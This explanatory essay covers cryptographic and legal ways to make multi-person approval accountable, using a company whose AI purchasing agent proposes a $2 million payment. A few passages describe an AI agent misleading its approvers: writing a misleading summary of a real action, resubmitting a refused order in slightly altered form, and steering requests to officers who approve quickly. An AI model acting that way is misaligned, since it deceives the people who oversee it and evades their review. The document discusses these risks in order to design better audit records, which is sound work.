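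Suppose Chloe has a vague doubt about the agent's invoice, but Ben, who knows the supplier well, has already approved it. If the company records the officers' discussion as well as their signatures, she may keep quiet rather than risk looking foolish. The company could make her silence less likely by naming the approvers but not recording their discussion, though it would lose evidence an investigator might want. It could also hide Ben's approval until Chloe has decided, but that is hard to combine with the arrangement Micali and colleagues prefer, in which officers know their co-signers before they sign.

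All of this evidence comes from settings that differ from the company's. The participants in Munich earned an average of 14.37 euros, while the officers have careers and perhaps $667,000 each at stake. None of the experiments compared signatures that name approvers with signatures that hide them. The people in the bribery games also knew when they were taking a bribe, but an officer reviewing an AI agent's proposal may not know that anything is wrong. A supplier who can mislead the agent with a doctored invoice doesn't have to bribe anyone, and the threat of being named won't deter officers who believe the payment is legitimate.

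## Can colluding signers be given reason to report one another?

Being named can deter Ana only if somebody eventually reads the names. If the company relies on a log, Ana, Ben and Chloe can sign with their key shares outside the approved procedure. If it relies on a tracing key, they can bribe its custodians with part of the $2 million. Either way, they succeed as long as everyone involved stays silent.

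Some cryptographers have therefore looked for ways to get conspirators to report one another. The aim is for collusion to leave at least one conspirator with evidence that an honest group could never produce, and to pay that person for handing it in.

### Evidence that someone sold a share

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, by Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), starts with a buyer called Trudy, who offers $100 for each share of a secret that Alice has split among several servers. To protect the sellers, Trudy asks only for scrambled shares that her software can still use.

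Under ordinary secret sharing, servers that sell their shares run little legal risk, because Alice created all the shares and could have fabricated any evidence against them. In a traceable scheme, each server gets its share through a joint computation that hides part of the result from Alice. If she later obtains Trudy's software and the scrambled shares, she can extract evidence that she couldn't have fabricated against at least one seller.

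Alice needs that material, which she might get because the police seized it or because Trudy was working for her all along. The construction also needs a threshold of at least four, so it wouldn't work for the company's three-of-five rule.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, consider a group that is too small to recover the secret and offers its shares for sale. The sellers' software contains some leaked shares and recovers the secret when someone supplies the rest. In their test, as Hoffmann (2024) describes it, an investigator enters different shares and uses the outputs to work out which shares the software contains. Software that stores earlier inputs is harder to test, and Farràs and Guiot (2026) prove an impossibility result for that case in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*.

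These methods could help the company if Ana sold her key share, but they don't help if she, Ben and Chloe sign the payment with their own shares, because none of them transfers a share.

### Evidence that a group opened a secret

Conspirators can also use their shares without showing them to anyone. In a multiparty computation, such as threshold ECDSA, several people run a protocol on their private inputs and learn only the result. A group could use the same technique to open a secret early without any member seeing anything that incriminates the others.

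Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this with hash functions in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*. A single computer can calculate hashes far faster than a multiparty computation can. Their scheme requires so many hashes to recover the secret that somebody has to calculate them on a single machine. That machine must then handle information that proves what the group did.

The proof goes to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. The shareholders deposit money with the contract before they receive their shares. If one of them submits a valid proof before the date when the group is allowed to open the secret, the contract confiscates a culprit's deposit. The proof no longer counts after that date. A dishonest dealer can't frame an honest shareholder, even by working with all the others.

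The scheme assumes that no single person controls enough shares to open the secret alone, because such a person would have no accomplice who could report them. The Multichain bridge, where one person reportedly controlled all the machines, would not have met this condition.

Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme so that it still produces a proof when the conspirators get help from a trusted third party, such as their own smart contract. In the new version, honest shareholders also do not have to compute any hashes jointly.

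Snitching suits a sealed bid or an embargoed document better than a signing key. A bid is meant to be revealed once, whereas FROST lets officers sign for years without anyone seeing the private key. The company could use a snitching scheme to split its key among the officers, but then a quorum could sign only if one of its members learned the whole key, and that member could sign alone afterwards. This might be acceptable for a reserve fund that the company expects to move once.

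### Evidence of secret decryption

*Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs*, by Chiang, David and colleagues, applies the same idea to encrypted messages that several key holders can jointly read. The sender picks a random input, puts it through a function that is easy for one machine to compute but infeasible in a multiparty computation, and uses the output to mask the message. The ciphertext contains the masked message, a threshold encryption of the input, and a commitment to the input, output and message.

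To read the message, the key holders must decrypt the input and run the function on it, so at least one of them sees the input. That person can then prove, in zero knowledge, that they can open the commitment and that they hold a key share. The proof shows that someone decrypted the message, but not who took part.

This could be useful for a TAPS whose tracing key is split among several custodians. If two of them secretly looked up who approved a payment, a self-incriminating proof would let at least one of them reveal the lookup. The TAPS designs described earlier use encryption without this feature, so someone would have to design a new TAPS.

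If only the finance director holds the tracing key, he can delete the proof. For this case, Chiang and colleagues propose encryption that he can open only after publishing a signed statement on a blockchain.

They point out that signing doesn't have this problem, because a signature is itself proof that somebody used the key. The company can learn of an unauthorised signature without special cryptography, but someone has to show it the signature.

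### Reporting an unlogged signature

Kelkar and colleagues study a service in which clients send requests, such as for a notary's signature, to a group of servers through a public log. If t servers answer a client privately, the log has no record of it, and the servers could sign two contradictory documents without anyone noticing.

But the client now has a valid signature on a message that isn't in the log. The client can prove this in zero knowledge, without revealing the message or the signature. A client who conspires with fewer than t servers can't produce such a proof, because together they can't make the signature.

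In the purchasing example, the supplier is the client. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe secretly sign the $2 million payment order and the supplier plans to give it to the bank next month. Until then, the company can't find the fraud by comparing its bank statement with its log, but the supplier or any of the three officers could report it.

The proof works with an ordinary FROST signature, so it shows that a quorum signed but doesn't identify the signers. If the company used a multisignature, the same kind of report could identify them.

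The log has to reveal something about each message, because if its entries completely hide what the servers signed, nobody can show that a particular signature is missing. A company that wants to keep its payments private could log a hash of each order rather than the order itself, provided the order includes enough randomness to stop outsiders from guessing its contents.

### Paying for the report

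Evidence is useless if everyone who has it prefers to stay quiet, so Kelkar and colleagues add a smart contract that holds a deposit from every signer and pays for reports.

Suppose each of the five officers deposits $1 million. The rules are:

- If nobody reports an unlogged signature, everyone's deposit stays where it is.
- If exactly one report arrives, the contract takes all five deposits and pays the reporter $3 million.
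- If two or more arrive, the contract takes all five deposits and pays no reward.

Reports are anonymous and encrypted until a deadline, so nobody can wait to see what the others do. The reward goes to a new cryptocurrency address.

Ana, Ben and Chloe would each get about $667,000 from the fraud. Silence is unstable because, if the other two stay silent, Ana can gain another $2 million by reporting: she would collect the $3 million reward and lose her $1 million deposit. Ben and Chloe would then lose $1 million each, leaving them $333,000 worse off than if they had refused to take part. If two officers report, all three end up $333,000 worse off.

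Every outcome after the fraud is therefore either unstable or bad for at least one conspirator. If the officers can all foresee this, whoever expects to lose will refuse to join. The contract rewards only a single report because otherwise all three could report and get their deposits back.

This reasoning assumes that the officers have a lot of foresight. If Ana expects to be the only one to report, the scheme gives her a reason to start a fraud. She could persuade Ben and Chloe to join, take her share, and then collect the reward. Ben and Chloe should anticipate this, but victims of fraud often don't anticipate being deceived.

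The reward can also be too large. In the basic version, a lone reporter receives all the deposits, here $5 million. Three officers could then sign a meaningless unlogged order, steal nothing, report themselves, and share a profit of $2 million at Dev's and Eve's expense. Limiting the reward to three deposits, as Kelkar and colleagues do in an example about a wallet service, removes this profit and leaves $2 million in the contract, which could repay the company.

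Dev and Eve still lose $1 million each for a fraud they had no part in. With a multisignature, the contract could take deposits only from the officers whose names were on the unlogged order.

### Smart collusion

The conspirators can also write a second contract of their own. Each puts money into it before signing the fraudulent order, and it punishes them if anyone reports. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion and compare it to a mafia's threats against informers.

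The reporting is anonymous, but the conspirators' contract can work without the reporter's identity. It can destroy all the conspirators' money as soon as the company's contract shows that someone has reported.

Conspirators can always deter reporting with a large enough penalty. However the company arranges its rewards, it can't pay out more than the five deposits, which total $5 million. A reporter who loses their own $1 million deposit can therefore gain at most $4 million, so reporting is never profitable if each conspirator stands to lose $4 million under the second contract. The same argument applies to any number of signers and any deposit, so no reporting scheme is safe against conspirators who can post unlimited deposits, even if the evidence identifies every conspirator.

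The company can still make collusion expensive. Retaliation deposits too small to make silence worthwhile can still guarantee that a reporter shares the reward. Suppose the conspirators agree that Ana will report and then compensate Ben and Chloe for their losses of $333,000 each. Ana has to put up at least $667,000 as security, because otherwise she could gain by keeping the whole reward and forfeiting the security. If she puts up slightly more, all three can profit from the fraud.

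In general, let D be each signer's deposit with the company and V each conspirator's gain. The scheme withstands retaliation deposits of up to

(t − 1)(D − V).

The paper's summary gives this limit as roughly (t − 1)D, which would be $2 million here. That is a good approximation only when the gain is small compared with the deposit. With t = 3 and D = $1 million, the limits are:

| Amount stolen | Gain per conspirator | Retaliation deposit the scheme withstands |
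|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $50,000 | $1,900,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $333,000 | $1,333,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $667,000 | $667,000 |
| $3,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If the officers could steal $2 million, the company would need a deposit of about $1.67 million from each of them, or $8.3 million in all, to withstand retaliation deposits of $2 million.

Deposits raise the limit more when the quorum is larger. Under an 11-of-15 rule, each extra dollar that every signer deposits raises the limit by ten dollars. If a thousand signers must all collude, an extra $1,000 from each raises it to nearly $1 million.

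Kelkar and colleagues also prove that no other scheme with the same deposit can do better if only one conspirator obtains the evidence, or if the scheme, before retaliation, leaves the conspirators a stable pattern of reporting from which they would jointly profit. The paper leaves open whether schemes outside these cases could offer more protection.

The conspirators may not need Ana's promise to share, because they could program a jointly controlled account to file the only report and divide the reward. In the example, each would recover their $1 million and keep the $667,000, without posting a retaliation deposit. A modified version of the scheme prevents this by reducing the reward and raising the deposits. Under its formula, each officer would need to deposit about $1.33 million to withstand the same $667,000 of retaliation. The company could instead accept reports only from accounts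 that one person controls, if it could verify this.

### Who will submit a signature that names its signers?

Incentives to report still matter when a multisignature is identifiable. Anyone who sees it can tell who signed, but someone has to show it to an investigator. Kelkar and colleagues argue that research on accountability often assumes a trusted person will do this, when that person may have reasons not to. Smart collusion can also include this person, by making them post a deposit that they lose if they come forward.

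How serious this is depends on who receives the signature. When the supplier gives the $2 million order to the bank, the bank gets a copy of the signature, and on a public blockchain everyone does, so no conspirator has to come forward. But if the officers secretly sign a promise to pay the supplier in five years, he may be the only other person who has the signature. Tracing with a TAPS also requires the custodians of the tracing key to be willing to use it.

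The supplier may be easier to turn into an informer than the officers. If the company requires the officers to keep their deposits in place for as long as they hold key shares, the supplier can report them at any time. To keep him quiet, they would have to hold his retaliation deposit indefinitely, because he could report them once they returned it.

Kelkar and colleagues expect that no client would lock up money forever for one secret signature. For a permanent service with clients who come and go, they conclude that deposits slightly larger than each server's gain are enough, however much the servers could demand from a client. This result, their most encouraging, depends on the reports being anonymous.

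The company doesn't fit the model perfectly, because a supplier who hopes to sell to it for years, unlike a passing client, may value future orders more than a reward. The cryptography can hide which signature he reported, but if the officers have signed only one secret order, they'll know who reported them.

### Deposits, gains and motives

The deposits are probably the hardest part for this company. Few employees could put up $1 million, and borrowing it wouldn't help much, since the lender would risk losing the money. Deferred pay might serve as a smaller deposit. Firms that run signing servers as a business are more likely to have the capital and can treat the deposit as a cost of the service.

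Someone also has to estimate what the conspirators could gain. For a wallet, the most they can steal is its balance. The same is true of the company's bank account if the bank has no daily limit, because three officers who can sign one fraudulent order can sign several. If the account holds $30 million, each officer could gain $10 million, and deposits of $1 million would deter nobody. A strict daily limit would reduce the deposits needed.

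When the gain from collusion is hard to observe, the client can state how much protection it wants and pay the signers a premium for larger deposits. Kelkar and colleagues doubt this would work for a general notary service, because a signature on a false document could be worth almost any amount and the client may not know how much.

All these results assume that participants want to maximise their money. Kelkar and colleagues contrast their impossibility result with a 2025 study by Gong, Kate and others, which found that rewards can deter collusion in secret sharing when everyone is rational and the conspirators have no retaliation contract. Malicious participants are a different problem under either approach. An officer who wants to ruin the company may not care about losing a deposit, and one threatened by a criminal gang may fear the gang more.

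The model omits fear and loyalty, which can keep people quiet even without a contract. In the bribery experiments described earlier, adding a monitor who might report the participants reduced corruption, but nobody appears to have tested these deposit schemes on real signers.

The proof shows only that somebody used three key shares, so a thief who copied them from the officers' laptops could sign an unlogged order, report it anonymously, and collect the $3 million reward. All five officers would lose their deposits, although none of them had colluded.

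## What must the record of an approved AI action show?

Most officers never plan a theft, so the company will use its approval records mainly for mistakes, disputes and routine audits. A signature that identifies Ana, Ben and Chloe is only one part of that record. In a few areas, legislators have already specified what else it must include.

### Two people for a biometric match

The EU's AI Act has a small version of the company's rule for remote biometric identification, in which an AI system might compare faces from a street camera with a database of wanted people. Under *Article 14*, which the European Commission reproduces online, whoever uses the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

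The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system's logs to be able to record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced the match, and which people verified the result.

According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of these systems, so this exception could cover a large share of cases.

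None of this applies yet. The start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU changed it with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley, another law firm. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves Articles 12 and 14 unamended but postpones them to 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

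Suppose five trained reviewers hold shares of one FROST key and any two of them can confirm a match. Their signature would prove that somebody used two key shares, but it wouldn't satisfy Article 12, which requires the reviewers' identities. A plain log entry with both reviewers' names would satisfy it. The article doesn't require the reviewers to sign anything, so an administrator who can edit the log could enter the wrong names.

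Signatures also can't prove that the two reviewers worked separately. One might have looked carefully while the other approved on a colleague's word. The log would need to include at least when each reviewer opened the images and when each decided.

Annex III doesn't list company purchasing, so these articles don't cover the $2 million payment. Even if they did, they would settle little about what its record must show. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for developers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to log and leaves this to each system's risk assessment. The Act's short list for biometric identification is an exception.

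### Whose signature is it?

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, an advanced electronic signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory and capable of identifying that person. The signatory must have sole control, with a high level of confidence, over the data used to make the signature. The signature must also be linked to the signed text so that any later change is detectable.

A FROST signature on the payment order meets the last condition. It fails the others if Ana is supposed to be the signatory, because it doesn't identify her and no single officer controls the key, which takes three people to use. Storing her signature share wouldn't help much, since any three officers can calculate everyone else's key share.

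The signature fits better if the company is the signer. eIDAS has a category for organisations, the electronic seal, whose conditions are similar except that the organisation must control the key. A FROST signature could probably serve as the company's seal on the order, but it wouldn't show who inside the company approved it. Even without that status, it could have value as evidence, because eIDAS doesn't let a court reject a signature merely for being electronic.

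If each officer has a personal key, each officer's signature can meet all four conditions. It is less clear how a court would treat a MuSig2 signature, which merges three people's contributions into one and relies on a list to identify them.

The US rule 21 CFR Part 11, which covers electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration rules, is stricter. If the company made medicines and its AI agent proposed releasing a batch for sale, each signature on the release would have to belong to one individual and could not be reused by or reassigned to anyone else. The signed record would also have to contain the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. An anonymous group signature can't meet these requirements by itself. The company would have to add personal signatures, and the group signature would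 then contribute nothing to compliance.

The "meaning" requirement would be useful for payments too. Ben may have checked the invoice while Chloe confirmed only that the money was in the budget. If both sign under the word "approved", an investigator may later blame Chloe for missing something she wasn't responsible for checking.

In European payment law, by contrast, the code that authorises a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026, *Approve What, Exactly?*). A FROST signature over the whole order would provide that tie just as well as three personal signatures. Whether a law permits anonymous approval therefore depends on whether it is meant to protect the content of a decision or to establish who made it.

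### Approval records for AI agents

Common software for AI agents provides neither kind of evidence. An October 2026 audit by Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the programs that run agents and pause them for approval. By their reading, none produces an approval record that a third party could verify. Two proposals from 2026 try to provide such a record.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, from the New Zealand firm Helixar. A person's approval becomes a token, a small file that travels with the task. It identifies the person, records in ordinary language what they authorised, and sets limits such as which tools the agent may use. Whenever one agent hands work to another, the software adds an entry with the agent's identifier, the time and a summary of the action. Each entry has a signature that covers the original approval and all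 earlier entries.

When several people must approve, they act in turn. Ana issues a token, Ben issues a second one that cites hers, and Chloe issues a third that cites Ben's. An auditor checks the three signatures and the two citations, and confirms that all three tokens belong to the same session.

This can be good evidence, but a citation contains only the earlier token's identification number, and the listed checks don't require the three authorisations to match. Ana might have authorised "pay the supplier $2 million" and Ben "settle the supplier's account". The protocol also uses this kind of citation when a new token replaces an old one, for example to give an agent wider powers. The auditor would have to compare the wording to find out whether Ben had joined Ana's approval or replaced it.

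What the tokens prove also depends on who holds the signing keys. In the first version, whoever issues a token makes all the signatures with their own key. If each officer issues tokens with a personal key, the three tokens are as reliable as three personal signatures. But if a company server issues tokens on the officers' behalf, the tokens prove only that the server recorded three approvals. Similarly, the agents' entries prove only what the issuer recorded, because the issuer signs them instead of the agents.

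Dalugoda plans to use threshold signatures in the next version so that several people can approve without waiting for one another. The paper doesn't specify a scheme, but FROST would be easy to adopt because it supports Ed25519, the Schnorr-type algorithm that the tokens already use. Anyone could then verify the whole approval with one short public key. But an auditor who now receives three signed authorisations would instead receive one signature from an unknown quorum, and the quorum could falsify any names written in the token.

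People can approve at the same time and still sign separately, as in the Accountability Proof Block, a design from *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026). It applies when a safety system has halted an AI agent and only a human may decide whether the agent can continue. The system assembles a block of evidence that includes the time, the cause of the halt, a unique event number, and a hash of what the agent had been doing. A person adds a second block with their identity, their decision (resume, refuse, or recalibrate the safety system), the reason, and the scope, then signs both blocks.

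In the version for several people, each person signs the same two blocks with a personal key, and the approval counts once enough different registered people have signed. If the company adapted this to payments, an auditor could see which three officers' keys were used and be sure that all three had signed identical text. With the linked tokens, the auditor would have to compare the signed texts to confirm that they were identical.

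Another drawback of the shared text is that the decision block has room for only one person's identity and one reason, so Ana, Ben and Chloe would all sign the same explanation. An auditor couldn't tell that Ben had spent an hour on the invoice and that Chloe had relied on Ben. The signed text doesn't list the co-signers either, so whoever stores the block could remove a fourth signature without leaving a trace, as a dishonest clerk could do for Dev in the 2001 paper on multisignatures.

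Fernandez tested the version for several people on 7,000 generated events with up to three signers, and the software classified every one correctly. It rejected approvals that had a forged signature, had too few signers, or counted one signer twice. These tests checked the programming but involved no human approvers, so they aren't evidence about how carefully people would use the system.

### Fields for the $2 million payment

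The laws and the two protocols each supply part of what the company needs, and the thefts described earlier suggest more. The table applies these requirements to the payment, but changes the story so that Dev refused before Chloe approved.

| Field | What the company should keep | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Payer, supplier, account number, amount, currency, expiry time and a one-time number | Did the bank pay what the officers approved? |
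| Proposing agent | The agent's identity and signature, its software version, its instructions, the documents it used and the summary it wrote | Did the mistake start with the agent? |
| Rule | "Three of these five officers", with the public keys valid that day | Were these three allowed to approve? |
| Approvers | Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's personal signatures on the same order, with what each was vouching for | Who decided, and on what point? |
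| Times | When the agent proposed the payment, when each officer first saw it, when each answered and when the bank paid | Did anyone have time to check it? |
| Refusals | Dev's signed refusal and his reason, and a note that Eve didn't answer | Did somebody see the problem? |
| Later changes | Corrections, withdrawn approvals, replaced keys and refunds, each as a new entry | Does the file still match what happened that day? |

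The company should record the exact action separately from the agent's description of it. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, trusted software uses the agent's actual command to build a description of each action, including the tool, every argument, all the recipients, the agent and the expiry time. The agent's own explanation goes in a separate box marked as untrusted, and the approver's signature doesn't cover it. This is sensible for deciding what to execute, but the company should also keep the explanation for audits, because Ben may have relied on it when he approved the payment.

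Dalugoda concedes that the token protocol can't detect an agent that records a misleading summary of a real action. An investigator can find the discrepancy by comparing the summary with the exact order, and the saved summary is evidence that the officers were misled. Keeping only a hash of the summary isn't enough, because a hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't recover the text if nobody kept a copy.

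The file should include the approval rule that applied at the time, because the rule may change. If the company later moves to four approvals out of six, an old payment with three will look improper without it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of AI agents that handle cryptocurrency, calls for a standard "Policy Decision Record" so that auditors can check how a system enforced its policy.

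A single timestamp per officer isn't enough, because Ben's hour of checking and Chloe's four seconds would look the same if the file recorded only when each of them pressed "approve". The times should come from a machine the officers don't control, since a signature alone doesn't establish when someone made it.

An approval deadline can do harm here. In tests, the single-signer version of the Accountability Proof Block expired five minutes after the system assembled the evidence. A similar limit on payments would reject the approval of Ben, the officer who read the invoice, and accept Chloe's.

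### Refusals and corrections

As with the Liquid withdrawal, the finished signature doesn't show whether Dev refused or was unavailable. The token protocol has no way to record that someone withheld authorisation.

The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse when people override an AI system, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve the system. In the purchasing agent's record, a refusal may be the most informative entry. Dev might have refused because he noticed that the supplier's account number had changed the week before. If Chloe could see his reason before she answered, she might refuse as well.

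The Accountability Proof Block allows a signed refusal, but with a threshold of three, the software would reject Dev's refusal for having too few signatures. The company should apply the threshold only to approvals and store every refusal, even one with a single signature.

The record should also link any new version of an order to the one an officer refused. Otherwise, an agent whose $2 million order was refused could propose a $1.99 million order to the same supplier an hour later, and the second record would not show the earlier refusal.

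Mistakes in the file need correcting, but the correction mustn't replace the original entry. For medicines, Part 11 requires audit trails to preserve the earlier information when someone changes a record. Software can help by chaining the entries, so that each one includes a code computed from the one before.

Fernandez tested such a chain by altering entries, reordering them and deleting some from the middle of the log, and the software detected all 500 attempts. Cutting off the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent, so somebody outside has to know how long the chain should be. Whoever holds the secret key used to compute the codes can also rewrite the whole log. The company could deal with both problems by sending the latest code to its outside auditor every evening.

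Keys also change. If Ana reports a stolen phone in June, the company should stop accepting signatures from the phone's key, but her approvals from March should remain checkable. For this purpose, the Accountability Proof Block stores the date on which each person's key stopped being valid. The company needs to keep the same kind of history for its register of officers.

### The same three officers

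An auditor who examines one payment at a time can miss a problem that names make easy to find. Suppose the company makes 200 large payments in a year, each with three valid approvals:

| Quorum | Payments |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | 164 |
| Ana, Ben and Dev | 12 |
| Ben, Chloe and Eve | 10 |
| Ana, Ben and Eve | 8 |
| Ana, Chloe and Dev | 6 |

Every payment complied with the rule. But if payments were spread evenly across the ten possible quorums, each quorum would approve about 20, and chance would rarely take one above about 30. The company believes it has five approvers but nearly always relies on the same three.

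There may be an innocent reason, such as Dev's travel or Eve's duties in another region, but the pattern is still a weakness. A thief who watches the company for a month can learn which three people to deceive, and a corrupt supplier can learn whom to bribe.

Refusals help explain the pattern. Dev and Eve each approved 18 payments, so they look alike in the table. Suppose the software asked Eve 20 times and Dev 60 times, and Dev refused 35 times. Those 35 payments went ahead with other officers' approval, and an auditor should start with them.

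The auditor should also ask who decides which officers receive a request. If the purchasing agent does, and its developers measure it by how many orders it completes, it might come to favour the officers who approve quickly, even if nobody intended this.

Approval times can also reveal that approvers aren't acting independently. If Chloe approves within ten seconds of Ben in 150 of their payments, she is probably following him, and the company has closer to two independent checks than three. A single file can't show this pattern, because one fast approval may just mean the invoice was simple.

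To test whether every halt gets resolved, Fernandez had software make the decisions and sign them as a single approver called Alice. With the default settings, it produced 1,800 signed blocks, all of them decisions to resume, and each block passed verification. A reviewer would have to count decisions across the blocks to see that Alice never refused. Stricter settings on the same events led to 727 refusals. Fernandez recommends comparing the stored blocks with the expected pattern of decisions, as a safeguard against approvers who misuse their keys.

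With FROST, an outsider can't do any of this from the signatures. A lender couldn't tell 164 payments by one quorum from 20 by each of the ten quorums.

Insiders can learn more about who signed if they cooperate. Dev knows which 182 payments he didn't sign, but each of those could have come from any of four quorums. If he and Eve compare notes, they find 164 payments that neither of them signed, which must have come from Ana, Ben and Chloe, the only quorum without either of them. So the signers are best hidden from the lender, the insurer and the shareholders, who have the least other information. The company's auditor could still count how many payments each quorum signed, using a log of personal approvals or a tracing key.

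The company could let outsiders count each officer's approvals without revealing names, either by labeling the five public keys "officer 1" to "officer 5" when it publishes them or by using the coded identifiers that the token protocol allows. The lender would then see that officers 1, 2 and 3 approve nearly everything, but it couldn't tell whether officers 2 and 3 were married.

Officers who know about the count can also try to distort it. Ana, Ben and Chloe could leave most routine payments to Dev and Eve and keep the ones they care about. The auditor should therefore repeat the count for the largest payments and for each supplier.

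### When approvers need protection

A record that lets an auditor identify the approvers can also help someone who wants to threaten them. Suppose the five officers work for a bank whose AI system proposes freezing accounts it links to a criminal gang, and three of them approve. If the notice to the account holders carries a multisignature that names those three, the gang can tell which officers to target. A FROST signature would show only that the bank approved the freeze.

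The gang can still threaten all five officers if it knows who they are. It can also threaten Ana in advance and demand the same proof of signing that a briber could. Hiding the quorum therefore protects officers better against revenge afterwards than against orders given under threat beforehand. No published research appears to have tested how either kind of signature affects approvers under threat, so the argument rests mostly on the comparison with secret ballots.

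Pressure can also come from inside the company. A finance director who wants a payment approved may care more about who refused than who agreed. Dev's 35 refusals are useful to an auditor, but a manager who wants to get rid of him could also use them as a list of complaints. Refusals may therefore need more protection than approvals. A tracing key can't protect them, because a refusal leaves no joint signature to trace. The company could encrypt the refusals so that only the outside auditor can read them, and show managers only whether a payment has received three approvals. Chloe would then no longer see Dev's warning under his name, but the software could pass on his reason anonymously.

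Secrecy can also work against an officer who was coerced. If Ana approves a payment because someone threatened her family, her signature is as valid as any other. A named record makes her look guilty, but it also leads investigators to her, and she can explain. With a private signature and no other record, they may never learn that anyone threatened her. The company could give each officer a second code that appears to work normally and silently alerts the auditor. The code helps only if the person making the threats can't see the alert.

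An approver may also still be in danger after the company no longer needs the name. Dalugoda notes that approval tokens may count as personal data under EU law and that companies should limit how long they keep them. Deleting the approver's name from a token would make the signature fail to verify, because the signature covers the name. If the token contains a code instead, the company can keep a separate list that matches codes and keys to people, and destroy it when nobody has a legitimate reason to ask who the approvers were. The old signatures would still verify, and an auditor could still see that the same three officers had approved 164 of 200 payments.
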